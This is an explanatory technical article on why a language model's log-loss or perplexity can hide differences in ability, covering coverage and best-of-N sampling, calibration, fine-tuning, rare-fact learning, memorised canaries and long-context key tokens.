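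These figures depend on how strictly one defines reliable, and the two earlier studies may share weaknesses that affect the results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* also says its conclusion applies to current practice and that better methods might change it. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports that better metrics have so far reduced the irregularities but not removed them. It adds that loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stay the same, even if the model's size, architecture or tokenizer changes. Hu and colleagues found a similar limit. Their logistic curves had about four times as much error on model series with different training text and architectures as on repeat runs of familiar series.

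A forecast is therefore most trustworthy when the larger model is trained on the same data and the smaller models already score above chance on the task. If none of the smaller models shows an ability, a smooth loss curve gives little information about when it will appear. Gold-answer BPB can still show whether the model is getting closer, if someone has thought of the task and written down the correct answers.

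## Why can two models with the same loss differ in ability?

Log-loss is an average, so two models can get the same score even if one predicts all of the text fairly well while the other predicts most of it very well and a few parts terribly. This difference matters when a model gets many attempts at a problem or when a developer trains it further. Loss also depends on the model's confidence, which doesn't affect its score on a test that only counts right answers.

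### The same average from different predictions

Suppose two models answer the same set of prompts, each with exactly one correct response. Model A gives the correct response a probability of 1/8 on every prompt. Model B gives it 1/2 on 90% of the prompts and 2⁻²¹, about one in two million, on the other 10%. A's surprisal is always 3 bits. B's is 1 bit on most prompts and 21 bits on the rest, which averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 21 = 3 bits. The two models have the same loss, but their chances of producing the correct response at least once are very different:

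| Samples per prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 41.4% | 84.4% |
| 16 | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| 64 | 99.98% | 90.0% |

B is much better at answering on the first attempt. A overtakes it at 18 samples and soon solves nearly every prompt, while B stays at 90%. B would need about 1.5 million samples for a 50% chance of solving one of its hard prompts. B is therefore the better choice when only a single answer is needed, and A is better when many answers can be generated and checked, for example by running programs against tests.

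### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose a measure that distinguishes such models. Let p(y|x) be the probability of response y to prompt x in the distribution that produced the training data, and let q(y|x) be the model's probability. For any number N, their coverage profile is

Cov_N = the probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N,

for a random prompt x and a random response y from the data. It is the share of responses that the model makes at least N times too improbable, so a lower value is better. In the example, p is 1 for the correct response. A's ratio is 8 on every prompt, so its Cov₁₆ is 0. B's ratio is 2 on the easy prompts and 2²¹ on the hard ones, so its Cov₁₆ is 0.1.

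The excess loss on whole responses is the average logarithm of the same ratio. A response with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ therefore adds almost 50 times as much to B's loss as one with a probability of 2⁻²¹. Both count equally in Cov₁₆, however, because 16 samples would miss either one.

Coverage determines whether best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and an automatic check picks the best, can work. If the correct response has a probability of 1/N, none of N samples will contain it about 37% of the time, and none of 3N samples about 5% of the time. If its probability is far below 1/N, N samples will almost never include it. Chen and colleagues compare the method's results with a given standard of good responses. They prove that, with a number of samples proportional to N, the shortfall is roughly proportional to Cov_N measured against that standard. The result assumes that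 the check can identify a correct response. If the check is unreliable, extra samples also create more chances of picking a wrong one.

Post-training by reinforcement learning similarly depends on the model sometimes producing a correct response. Training makes rewarded responses more probable, so it has nothing to reinforce on a prompt where every sampled response is wrong. In a common idealised version, the developer rewards correct responses but penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities. The best solution multiplies the odds of a correct response on each prompt by a fixed factor. If the factor is 400, A's success rate on a single sample rises from 12.5% to 98%, while B's rises from 45% to 90% and is still only 0.02% on its hard prompts.

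Real training may do better than this if practice on easy prompts also teaches the model to solve hard ones. Chen and colleagues say the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to work are unknown, but they cite ample evidence that current methods can fail without coverage.

Training text also contains many wrong answers, so a model that matched it perfectly would still make mistakes. Best-of-N can still work in this case. If responses from the data are correct 10% of the time, and the model's coverage at N/10 is 0.01, the error of best-of-N is about 0.1. But if the data contain almost no good responses to a kind of prompt, covering the data doesn't help.

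### Why training improves coverage faster than loss

A low loss guarantees some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that, for N larger than e,

Cov_N ≤ (excess loss on the whole response, in nats) / (ln N − 1).

For A and B, the excess loss is 3 bits, or 2.08 nats, so this limit is 0.66 at N = 64. The actual values are 0 and 0.1. The limit is usually useless for long responses, because even a small excess of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the formula then gives no information until N exceeds 1.3 billion.

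Coverage can be good even when the total excess loss is large. Suppose a biased coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses on average, and a model estimates this probability from 500 tosses. There is a 61% chance that those tosses include no heads, in which case the model gives heads a probability of zero. Its expected loss on new tosses is then infinite, because heads can still occur. But its coverage is excellent, because it misses only 0.1% of outcomes. If heads were common enough to affect coverage much, the 500 tosses would probably have included some.

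The main theorem extends this argument to language models. Suppose a model assigns 2% of the 10,000 responses in a training set probabilities at least 1,000 times too low. Each of these 200 responses adds at least 6.9 nats to its loss compared with the true probabilities, for a total of at least about 1,380 nats. Training selects the model with the lowest total loss, so it would select this one only if its loss on the other responses were lower than that of the true probabilities by about the same amount. A model can lower its loss a little by fitting chance patterns in the sample, but large reductions are extremely unlikely unless the range of possible models is very flexible. Training on log-loss therefore tends to reject models with poor coverage.

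The resulting limit on Cov_N shrinks as the training set grows, and part of it also shrinks as N grows, because each missed response adds at least log N to the loss. The limit doesn't directly depend on response length, unlike the limit on excess loss. In this sense coverage generalises faster than log-loss, so a model can have good coverage of new prompts while its loss on them is still high.

The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution exactly, and that training finds the setting with the lowest loss on the training data. Real networks may satisfy neither assumption. Developers train them by gradient descent, which makes a long series of small adjustments to the parameters. Chen and colleagues have results for this method only in simplified linear models, where ordinary gradient descent can give poor coverage of long responses and rescaling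 the adjustments fixes this. The proof also treats all training text as prompts with responses, and assumes that prompts in later use come from the same distribution as those in training.

### When a lower loss means worse coverage

Chen and colleagues also trained small networks to find paths through graphs, and in one experiment coverage got worse while the loss was still falling. Each graph had four valid paths. The training data followed one rule for choosing a path in 90% of graphs and the opposite rule in the rest, depending on a feature of the graph that was too hard for the network to learn. Before this stage, the network had practised both rules equally often.

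A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. A network that can't tell the two kinds of graph apart might give each rule's path a probability of 50%. Its loss is 1 bit, one sample is right half the time, and eight samples include the right path 99.6% of the time. If it learns to give the common rule 90% and the rare one 10%, its loss falls to 0.47 bits and one sample is right 82% of the time. But eight samples include the right path only 95.7% of the time, because they often miss the rare rule's path. The second network is better calibrated and has a lower loss, but it does worse at best-of-8 sampling.

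In the experiment, loss and coverage predicted success about equally well when the network had few attempts, but coverage predicted it better when the network had many. The task was artificial and designed to produce this effect, so it doesn't show how often large models lose coverage as their loss falls.

Nobody can calculate coverage directly on ordinary text, because the true probabilities are unknown. Chen and colleagues suggest a tournament for choosing among a few saved copies of a model. For each pair of copies, the evaluator counts how many test responses one copy makes at least N times less probable than the other does. The winner is the copy whose highest count against any rival is lowest. In the graph experiment, the tournament picked better copies than choosing by lowest loss did.

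### Confidence against accuracy

Many tests count only whether a model's preferred answer is right, while log-loss also depends on how much probability the model gave it. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse this with a simple model that chooses between two options. It always gives its preferred option the same probability c, and its preferred option is right in a share a of cases. Its loss is

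loss = a · log₂ (1/c) + (1 − a) · log₂ (1/(1 − c)).

Many combinations of confidence and accuracy give the same loss, and plotting them produces what they call an iso-perplexity curve. A model with 70% confidence and 70% accuracy has a loss of 0.88 bits. Other models need these accuracies to match it:

| Confidence | Accuracy needed for a loss of 0.88 bits |
|---|---|
| 60% | 75.3% |
| 70% | 70.0% |
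| 80% | 72.0% |
| 90% | 77.0% |
| 99% | 86.9% |

A model with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy therefore has a higher loss than the first model, although it is right more often. A model that is too cautious can also have a higher loss than a less accurate one. With 60% confidence and 90% accuracy, a model's loss is 0.80 bits, while a model with 80% confidence and 77% accuracy has a loss of 0.78 bits.

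In this simple setting, these reversals require at least one badly calibrated model, because if confidence always equals accuracy, a lower loss always means a higher accuracy. But real models are more confident on some questions than on others, so even perfectly calibrated models with the same loss can differ in accuracy. Suppose one model is certain and correct on half the questions and guesses on the rest, while another assigns 89% probability to its preferred option on every question and is right 89% of the time. Both are calibrated and have a loss of 0.50 bits, but the first model's accuracy is 75% and the second's is 89%.

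To see how often choosing a model by its loss gives the wrong one in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network on the parity task, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it for 5,000 steps on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of similar length, copies with lower loss were strongly likely to be more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between loss and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy on these long strings was also one of the most confident and had one of the worst losses.

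This is a single small task that networks of this type are unusually bad at extending to longer inputs, but the result agrees with the calculations above. Training on log-loss pushes a model towards calibration on text like its training data but doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar text. Such reversals are therefore much less likely on a test set drawn from familiar sources than on a new kind of problem.

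### Confident errors in long texts

Veličković and colleagues also prove that some confident errors can have almost no effect on the average loss, using the example of a model that has to copy a string of bits. Their proof relies on a theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. According to the theorem, changing a small enough fraction of a long input only slightly changes the output probabilities of a Transformer, the usual kind of network in language models. This holds for most common methods of encoding word order.

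Suppose a model can confidently copy a certain string at any length, and we flip one bit of a very long version. The model's probabilities hardly change, so it outputs the original string, and its copy is wrong at one position. If the string has 10,000 bits and the model gives each output bit a probability of 0.999, the loss rises from 0.0014 to 0.0024 bits per symbol, and this increase shrinks as the string gets longer.

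The same pattern appeared in a small network trained only to copy and in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The models had to copy either a string of 0s or a string of 0s ending in a 1. As the strings grew longer, the models became less likely to copy the final 1, while their losses on the two strings moved closer together. The results for Gemma were noisier because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

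The proof shows that such strings exist, but not how common they are in ordinary text or how long a document must be before the effect matters. It also depends on counting a copy with one wrong bit in 10,000 as a failure. For documents of ordinary length, a very low loss doesn't guarantee that every token is right, which matters most when the task depends on one particular token.

### The same loss, but different results after fine-tuning

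Developers often adapt a base model by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) found that models with the same loss could differ in how well they transferred to other tasks. Further training tended to improve transfer even after the loss had stopped falling. Among models with the same loss, larger ones did better than smaller ones, and models trained by standard methods did better than models deliberately trained to transfer badly.

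Liu and colleagues' finding about size seems to conflict with the experiments by Du and colleagues and by Qin and colleagues, in which models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well. But those experiments tested base models directly and covered a wide range of losses. Liu and colleagues found the differences mainly where the loss was close to the lowest achievable level and could no longer distinguish the models.

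Two models with the same loss can respond differently to fine-tuning, because loss depends only on the probabilities a network produces, while fine-tuning changes the parameters that produce them. Suppose part of a network multiplies two parameters. The pairs 1 × 1 and 10 × 0.1 both give 1, so the loss is the same. But gradient descent adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the product, so at the same learning rate, the product changes about 50 times as much for the second pair.

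In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and usually has a strength of 0.1. They trained several versions of OLMo-2-1B, which has 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens each. They then fine-tuned each version on six collections of worked solutions to questions in mathematics, medicine and other subjects.

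The version with a weight decay of 0.1 had a loss of 2.6088 nats per token. The losses with 0.3 and 1.0 were higher, at 2.6208 and 2.7064, but both versions did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Chance could explain part of the smaller gap in loss. The larger gap is about 0.03 bits per byte at 4.4 bytes per token, far more than the usual variation between training runs. Han and colleagues took the version with 0.1 from an earlier study, so other differences in training may have contributed to the results.

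They found a similar pattern in other models, although they tried only a few settings for the largest one and for the longest training:

| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Weight decay with the lowest loss | Weight decay with the best results after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
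| OLMo-2-1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Even in these experiments, models with a lower loss usually did better after fine-tuning. But there were exceptions, so a developer who picks a training setting by loss alone may miss the best one. Han and colleagues also found that stronger weight decay made some information, such as the topic of a text, easier to read from the network's internal features. This may be why fine-tuning worked better, but they did not test that. They note that the results may not hold for reinforcement learning or for much larger models, where a lower loss may matter more.

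Language models for chemistry give a more extreme example. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained networks on molecules written as strings of symbols and then tested them on 36 tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is active against HIV. The loss fell steadily over four passes through the data, but results after fine-tuning levelled off before the end of the first pass. Sagawa and Kojima also tested the networks without fine-tuning them, by training only a linear predictor on their internal features. On 26 of the 36 tasks, the predictor's results tended to get worse as the network's loss fell.

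Larger chemical models usually had both lower loss and better results, so loss was still somewhat informative. The experiment is weak evidence about chatbots, because these models filled in hidden symbols instead of predicting the next one, and the largest had only 204 million parameters. But it does show that a model can keep getting better at predicting a kind of text without becoming more useful for a task whose answers don't appear in that text.

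Sagawa and Kojima also tested whether other measurements of the base model could replace loss. One was the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the loss rises when the parameters change slightly. Liu and colleagues had linked curvature to how well models transfer, but in these tests it mostly fell along with the loss and did not reliably predict results on the chemical tasks. Sagawa and Kojima recommend testing candidate models on a small sample of the intended task instead.

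### What post-training does to loss and calibration

Post-training usually raises a model's loss on ordinary text. A base model's probabilities are already close to the best its training can achieve on such text, so changing them for another purpose tends to make them worse. The increase may be small if the developer keeps the model close to its original probabilities. On text that resembles the post-training examples, such as polite answers to questions, the loss may fall.

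A higher loss after post-training doesn't mean the model gives worse answers. Suppose a base model assigns probabilities of 70% and 30% to two possible answers, and these match how often each is right. Post-training that rewards correct answers might sharpen the probabilities to 84% and 16%. The expected loss rises from 0.88 to 0.97 bits, and the model becomes overconfident. But if it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right 64% of the time instead of 58%. If it always picks the likelier answer, it is right 70% of the time both before and after post-training.

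OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the base model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, but the post-trained model's probabilities matched much less well. How much calibration a model loses depends on the post-training method, and developers can also reward a model for stating its uncertainty correctly.

Loss also depends on the format of the text. A chat model has learned to reply inside a conversation, with special tokens marking each turn, and its post-training may have included little plain text such as encyclopedia articles. If it has a higher loss than its base model on such an article, it may still know everything in the article. The base model's loss is better evidence of what the model learned from text, though tests of the finished model are a better guide to what it will do for a user.

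Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it could do before. Han and colleagues tested their models on five common-sense benchmarks before and after fine-tuning. The models that adapted best also tended to score highest on these benchmarks afterwards, but some had lost more of their earlier performance.

### Why loss doesn't measure a reasoning model's ability

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, sometimes thousands of tokens, before it answers. The probability of its final answer is

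P(answer | question) = Σ P(steps | question) · P(answer | question and steps),

where the sum runs over every text the model might write as its steps. Evaluators usually compute the loss on a correct answer in one pass, by placing the answer directly after the question. This leaves out the steps. A model might give the right result of a long calculation a probability of only 2% if it has to answer immediately, but reach it in 80% of attempts if it can work through the problem first.

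A model's loss on a worked solution is a better measure of its ability than its loss on the bare answer, but still an imperfect one. If a reference solution has 300 tokens and the model's loss on it is 0.5 bits per token, the model gives that exact text a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰. It will effectively never write this solution, but it may easily solve the problem in other words or by another method.

Chen and colleagues therefore define a version of coverage for final answers, which adds up the probabilities of all the reasoning texts that lead to the same answer. It is at least as good as coverage of complete responses and can be better. It is also sufficient for best-of-N sampling when only the answer counts. There are too many possible reasoning texts to add up all their probabilities, so an evaluator has to estimate this coverage by running the model on the problem many times.

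A benchmark score also depends on how long the model may reason and whether it can use tools such as a calculator, so the same model, with the same loss on a given text, can have several different scores. Loss is still a useful measure of the base model that a developer turns into a reasoning model, because post-training usually works better when the base model predicts text better.

### Who can measure the probabilities?

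To compute log-loss on a text, an evaluator needs the model's probability for every token in it. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model, such as Gemma, Llama, Qwen or OLMo, can compute these probabilities. Some developers publish both the base model and the post-trained version, so evaluators can compare the two directly. Others release only the post-trained version.

Companies that keep their weights private decide what their interfaces return, and they sometimes change this. In 2025, OpenAI and Google offered token probabilities for some of their models, and Anthropic offered none. These probabilities were mainly for tokens in the model's own reply, with a short list of likely alternatives at each step. They can help a user judge a model's confidence in a short answer, but they aren't enough to compute log-loss on a chosen text, because the tokens that add most to the loss are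 improbable and usually missing from the list.

An evaluator who can see only a model's replies can still ask the same question many times and count the correct answers. This measures success directly and includes any reasoning steps, but it can't measure small probabilities. If 64 attempts produce no correct answer, the true success rate could be anything up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. The evaluator can't tell whether getting a correct answer would take a few hundred attempts or, as on model B's hard prompts, more than a million.

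## What can an average over all text hide?

An average over all text can hide almost everything a model has or hasn't learned about a rare subject. Each subject affects the overall score in proportion to the amount of text about it, so knowing everything about a very rare subject changes the score by far less than the measurement noise. The score can also barely change when a model memorises a secret, or learns to predict the few words in a long document that depend on something many pages back. Scoring particular subjects or tokens separately recovers much of this information.

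### The overall score as a weighted sum

Suppose an evaluator sorts a test set into domains, such as news, code and chemistry. If domain i fills a share sᵢ of the bytes, and the model scores BPBᵢ on it, then

overall BPB = Σ sᵢ · BPBᵢ.

This formula is exact because the total surprisal is the sum of the domains' surprisals, and each domain's surprisal is its score times its length in bytes. The formula also holds for loss per token, with shares of tokens instead of bytes.

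If one byte in 100,000 belongs to text about a certain subject, and knowing the subject saves 0.3 bits per byte on that text, the overall score improves by 0.3 / 100,000, or 0.000003 bits per byte. The scores of two training runs of the same small model typically differ by several hundred times as much. The subject would have to make up a third of one percent of the test set to move the overall score by 0.001.

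A larger test set is not a practical solution. Ten million bytes of text would contain about 100 bytes on the subject, or a sentence or two. Maliyawala and Lisal measured the gap between their two models to within about 0.003 bits per byte. This uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so reducing it to 0.000003 would take a million times as many. Even a perfectly measured average wouldn't show where a change came from. If a model lost all knowledge of the subject but improved by 0.000003 bits per byte on everything else, its score would stay the same.

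Experiments with facts of known frequency show that models often don't learn rare subjects in step with everything else, so the overall score may not be a good indirect guide to how well a model has learned them.

### Facts too rare to be worth learning

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) generated biographies of invented people and mixed them with ordinary web text. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, in sentences whose wording and order changed every time. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture, then tested whether each model could complete a fact exactly when given the beginning of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

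In one experiment, they trained models of 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens each and varied only the mixing ratio, which is the biographies' share of the training tokens. There were 320,000 biographies, and the accuracies are averages over three runs:

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

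These ratios are high, but each biography is still a small share of the training text, about a millionth at a ratio of 30%.

Model size had a similar effect. With the ratio fixed, accuracy stayed near zero up to a critical size and then rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was larger when the ratio was lower. Longer training barely helped below the threshold. At a ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model 16 times longer, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so all-or-nothing marking doesn't explain the jumps.

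Gu and colleagues attribute the thresholds to how training divides a model's limited capacity. Suppose a fact takes 10 bits of capacity to store and reduces surprisal by 10 bits once in every million predictions. Storing it lowers the average loss by 0.00001 bits per prediction. If the same capacity could lower the average loss by 0.00002 bits by improving predictions of web text, the model would do better without the fact. A larger model has already captured more of the patterns in web text, so extra capacity improves those predictions less, and at some size storing the fact lowers the average loss more.

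To make this precise, let M be the model's capacity in bits, r the mixing ratio and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Each bit used for facts lowers the overall loss by r·p until the model has stored them all. Suppose that the loss on web text is C + A·m^(−α) when the model devotes m bits to it, as scaling laws suggest. One more bit for web text then lowers the overall loss by (1 − r)·A·α·m^(−α−1), which shrinks as m grows. The lowest overall loss comes from devoting all capacity to web text until this gain falls to r·p, and all further capacity to facts. Setting the two gains equal gives the critical capacity:

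M = [(1 − r)·A·α / (r·p)]^(1/(α+1)).

A model below this capacity learns none of the facts, even if it could store them all. Above this capacity, each additional bit lets the model learn more facts until it has learned them all. When the facts are a small part of the training text, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is therefore proportional to 1/M^(α+1).

The researchers tested this relation on 10,000 biographies with widely varying frequencies. The scaling of the loss on web text predicted an exponent of 1.283, and they measured 1.152. At the measured value, a model with ten times as many parameters learns facts that are about 14 times rarer. They also tested the released Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 model families on 14,000 questions about real facts, using Wikipedia page views to roughly estimate each fact's frequency. Larger models in each family could generally answer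 questions about less popular facts, again roughly following a power law, but the exponent differed between families.

In this account, rare facts are hard to see in the overall score and slow to be learned for the same reason. Each contributes very little to the average over all text, which is what training minimises. A model can therefore learn more from less data. Models with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies when these made up a small share of the training data. When Gu and colleagues kept half of the biographies, so that each one appeared more often, accuracy rose to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, accuracy was near zero.

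The thresholds were sharp partly because all the biographies had the same form. A real subject includes common and rare facts, some easier to learn than others, so Gu and colleagues expect the number of facts a model learns about it to grow less abruptly, though a single fact may still have a threshold. The theory also assumes that training makes the best use of a model's capacity, which real training may not do. Still, the result is another reason not to judge large models by small ones, since a small model may learn nothing about a rare subject that a larger model learns well from the same text.

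The effect extends beyond memorised facts. Gu and colleagues found similar thresholds when they mixed in exercises on calculating the slope of a line between two points. In a typical run, the model saw less than 5% of the possible exercises but solved 60% of the test questions, so it had learned a general method.

### Rare facts and characters in ordinary text

Models trained on real text show a similar dependence on frequency. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models on the English Wikipedia, a smaller and a larger version of each of four network designs. They estimated how often each fact occurred by counting the sentences that mentioned both its subject and its answer. They tested whether a model gave a higher probability to the true sentence, such as one naming the capital of Uganda, than to versions with wrong answers.

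| Average accuracy | Facts in fewer than 1,024 sentences | Facts in 1,024 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models (172 to 247 million parameters) | 27.1% | 83.4% |
| Larger models (355 to 432 million) | 30.2% | 84.1% |

Within every design, the larger model correctly answered more questions about the less frequent facts. On the frequent facts, two of the four larger models did slightly worse than their smaller versions. The overall accuracies suggest that only about 3% of the questions concerned frequent facts, so the results for those facts are less certain. The frequency counts are also rough, since a sentence can mention two things without stating the fact that connects them.

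The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models tend to improve mostly on frequent facts. This is compatible with Christoph and colleagues' results if models learn frequent facts first and then differ mostly on rarer ones. However, frequency doesn't fully determine what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked individual facts over stretches of 20,000 training steps. The models learned some facts that appeared at most ten times in a stretch and forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

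An average can also level off before a model has learned a rare skill. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) studied how a model learns to write characters missing from its tokenizer's vocabulary. The model has to spell such a character as a sequence of bytes, and UTF-8 allows only certain sequences. They trained a model with 355 million parameters on 80 billion tokens of Chinese, Japanese, Korean and English. Perplexity levelled off after about 2.1 billion tokens, but the model's ability to complete a rare character with valid bytes, given only the character's first bytes, levelled off after about 4.2 billion.

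When Moon and colleagues gave the model only the first byte of four-byte characters it had never seen, it produced the same emoji in all 43 cases. That emoji was the only four-byte character in its training text. Such errors barely affect perplexity because the characters are so rare.

The delay is modest evidence for a separate skill. Moon and colleagues ran the training only once, and they acknowledge that common tokens dominate overall perplexity, so part of the delay may reflect the slower learning of rare tokens. When a sentence led up to the character, valid spelling instead levelled off before perplexity did. But valid bytes often spelled the wrong character, and even with this context the model produced the right one only about 60% of the time.

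### Memorised secrets

The smallest thing an average can hide is a single string, such as a password or an identity number that appeared in the training text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a way to measure how strongly a model has memorised one. They insert a random string, which they call a canary, into the training text. After training, they compare the model's probability for the canary with its probabilities for all the other strings they might have inserted. The canary's exposure is

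exposure = log₂ (number of possible strings) − log₂ (rank of the canary),

where rank 1 is the most probable string. If the canary contains nine random digits, there are a billion possibilities, and the highest exposure is 29.9. A canary at rank 1,000 has an exposure of 19.9. If the model has memorised nothing, the canary lands about halfway down the list on average, which gives an exposure of about 1, as Jagielski explains in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (2023).

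Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to 5 megabytes of financial news, then trained a small network of a kind common at the time on the combined text. The network's total surprisal on this sentence was 14.63 bits, the lowest among the billion versions with different nine-digit numbers. The next lowest was 18.56 bits, for a version that differed by one digit. Without memorisation, nine random digits alone would take 29.9 bits, so memorisation saved at least 15 bits. Averaged over 5 million bytes, that saving is about 0.000003 bits per byte. An ordinary test set wouldn't contain the sentence, so its score wouldn't reveal the memorisation.

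Models with similar scores can differ greatly in what they have memorised. Carlini and colleagues inserted a sequence of eight random words five times into Wikipedia text, then trained many versions of a language model on it with different training settings. Exposure, a measure of how strongly a model has memorised the sequence, correlated only weakly with test perplexity (−0.32). The version with the best perplexity had memorised the words so strongly that an attacker could have extracted them, while others with similar perplexity had memorised them much less. Memorisation also began early in training, long before the loss on new text started to rise, so stopping training when that loss is lowest doesn't prevent it.

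Asking a model to write out secrets it has memorised can miss some of them. In the experiment with the random number, the memorised number began with 2, but the most probable first digit was 0. A user who always took the most probable digit would never have found the number without knowing how it began. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure because comparing probabilities can reveal slight memorisation that doesn't show in the model's output.

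Current language models have also memorised between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences, according to estimates cited in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). The paper cautions that these are averages for particular models, datasets and extraction methods. Some passages are much more likely to be memorised than others, for example because many copies of them exist.

A low loss on a passage doesn't prove memorisation, since the passage may just be easy to predict. The low loss on memorised passages also stands out less in larger models. According to *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026), larger models fit all their training data more closely, so their average loss on it approaches their loss on memorised passages. Exposure avoids this problem by comparing the canary with equally random strings that the model never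 saw. Its main limitation is that someone has to insert the canary before training. *Hubble* (2025), a set of open models, makes such tests easier for outside researchers because its developers inserted various texts into the training data a known number of times.

### Key tokens in long documents

Most words in a long document can be predicted fairly well from the last few paragraphs, so a model can score well on long documents without being able to use the earlier pages. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, which could read only 4,096 tokens at once, had a perplexity comparable to that of models made for much longer texts.

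Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give an example in *What Is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* In one test, a model reads a long list of labelled numbers and then has to repeat one of them. The expected reply is a full sentence containing the label and the number. The model can copy nearly all of that sentence from the question and needs the list only for the number. Loss on the number alone closely tracked accuracy on the test, while loss on the rest of the sentence showed almost no relation to accuracy.

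To find such tokens in ordinary text, they use a strong model as an evaluator. It predicts each token twice, once with the full preceding text and once with only the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

- The full text raises the logarithm of its probability by more than 2 nats, which multiplies the probability by at least 7.4.
- Its probability with the full text is more than e⁻², or about 13.5%. This excludes tokens that remain hard to predict even with all the context.

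In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens met the first condition. Fang and colleagues then scored nine models on these reports with LongPPL, which is perplexity on key tokens only, and compared the results with three benchmarks for long texts.

| Benchmark | Correlation with ordinary perplexity | Correlation with LongPPL |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.11 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.31 | −0.86 |
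| RULER | 0.33 | −0.84 |

A model can have a lower average loss than another and still be worse at predicting key tokens. Suppose 5% of tokens are key tokens. Model A has a loss of 2.00 nats on ordinary tokens and 0.50 on key tokens, while model B has losses of 1.95 and 1.20. B has the lower average loss, 1.913 against 1.925, but it typically gives key tokens a probability of about 30%, compared with about 61% for A.

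Nine models is a small sample, but the difference between the two columns is large, and the correlations were about as strong with a much smaller evaluator, Llama-3.1-8B. They were weaker when each model chose its own key tokens. The method can't reveal an ability the evaluator lacks, because it excludes tokens the evaluator fails to predict.

Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging is part of the problem but argue that log-loss itself also favours less confident models, especially on long texts. LongPPL, a measure built for long texts, may not help elsewhere. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of writing out short chains of reasoning. Two versions of LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 with its results for Gemma-3 4B, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity.

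Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned models with a loss that gives more weight to tokens that benefit from the full text. In the best case, Llama-2-7B reached 46% accuracy on LongEval, compared with 24% after fine-tuning on the ordinary average. With a different training text, the new loss made little or no difference on that benchmark.

### Scores by domain and by token

Reporting each domain's score separately is the simplest way to recover what the overall score hides. *Paloma* (2023) does this for 546 domains of English text and code from 16 sources. A difference of 0.3 bits per byte in one domain then appears as 0.3, instead of as 0.000003 in the overall score. Readers who know each domain's share of the text can still compute the overall score, or they can use other weights that better suit their purpose.

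Measuring a subject separately also takes far less text if the evaluator deliberately collects documents about it. Suppose the gap between two models varies across documents with a standard deviation of 0.2 bits per byte. With 25 documents on the subject, the average gap has a standard error of 0.04, which is small enough to detect a gap of 0.3. If one document in 100,000 is about the subject, a random sample would need about 2.5 million documents to include 25 of them. Researchers who filter a subject out of a model's training data therefore need a test on that subject to see the effect.

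Scoring each domain separately makes chance findings more likely. If two models were equally good in all 546 of Paloma's domains, and an evaluator tested each domain at the usual 5% level, about 27 domains would still show a significant difference. A surprising result in one domain therefore needs confirmation on new documents. Scores also depend on how the domains are defined. Paloma's domains come from existing labels such as web addresses, which may put several subjects into one domain or spread one subject over many.

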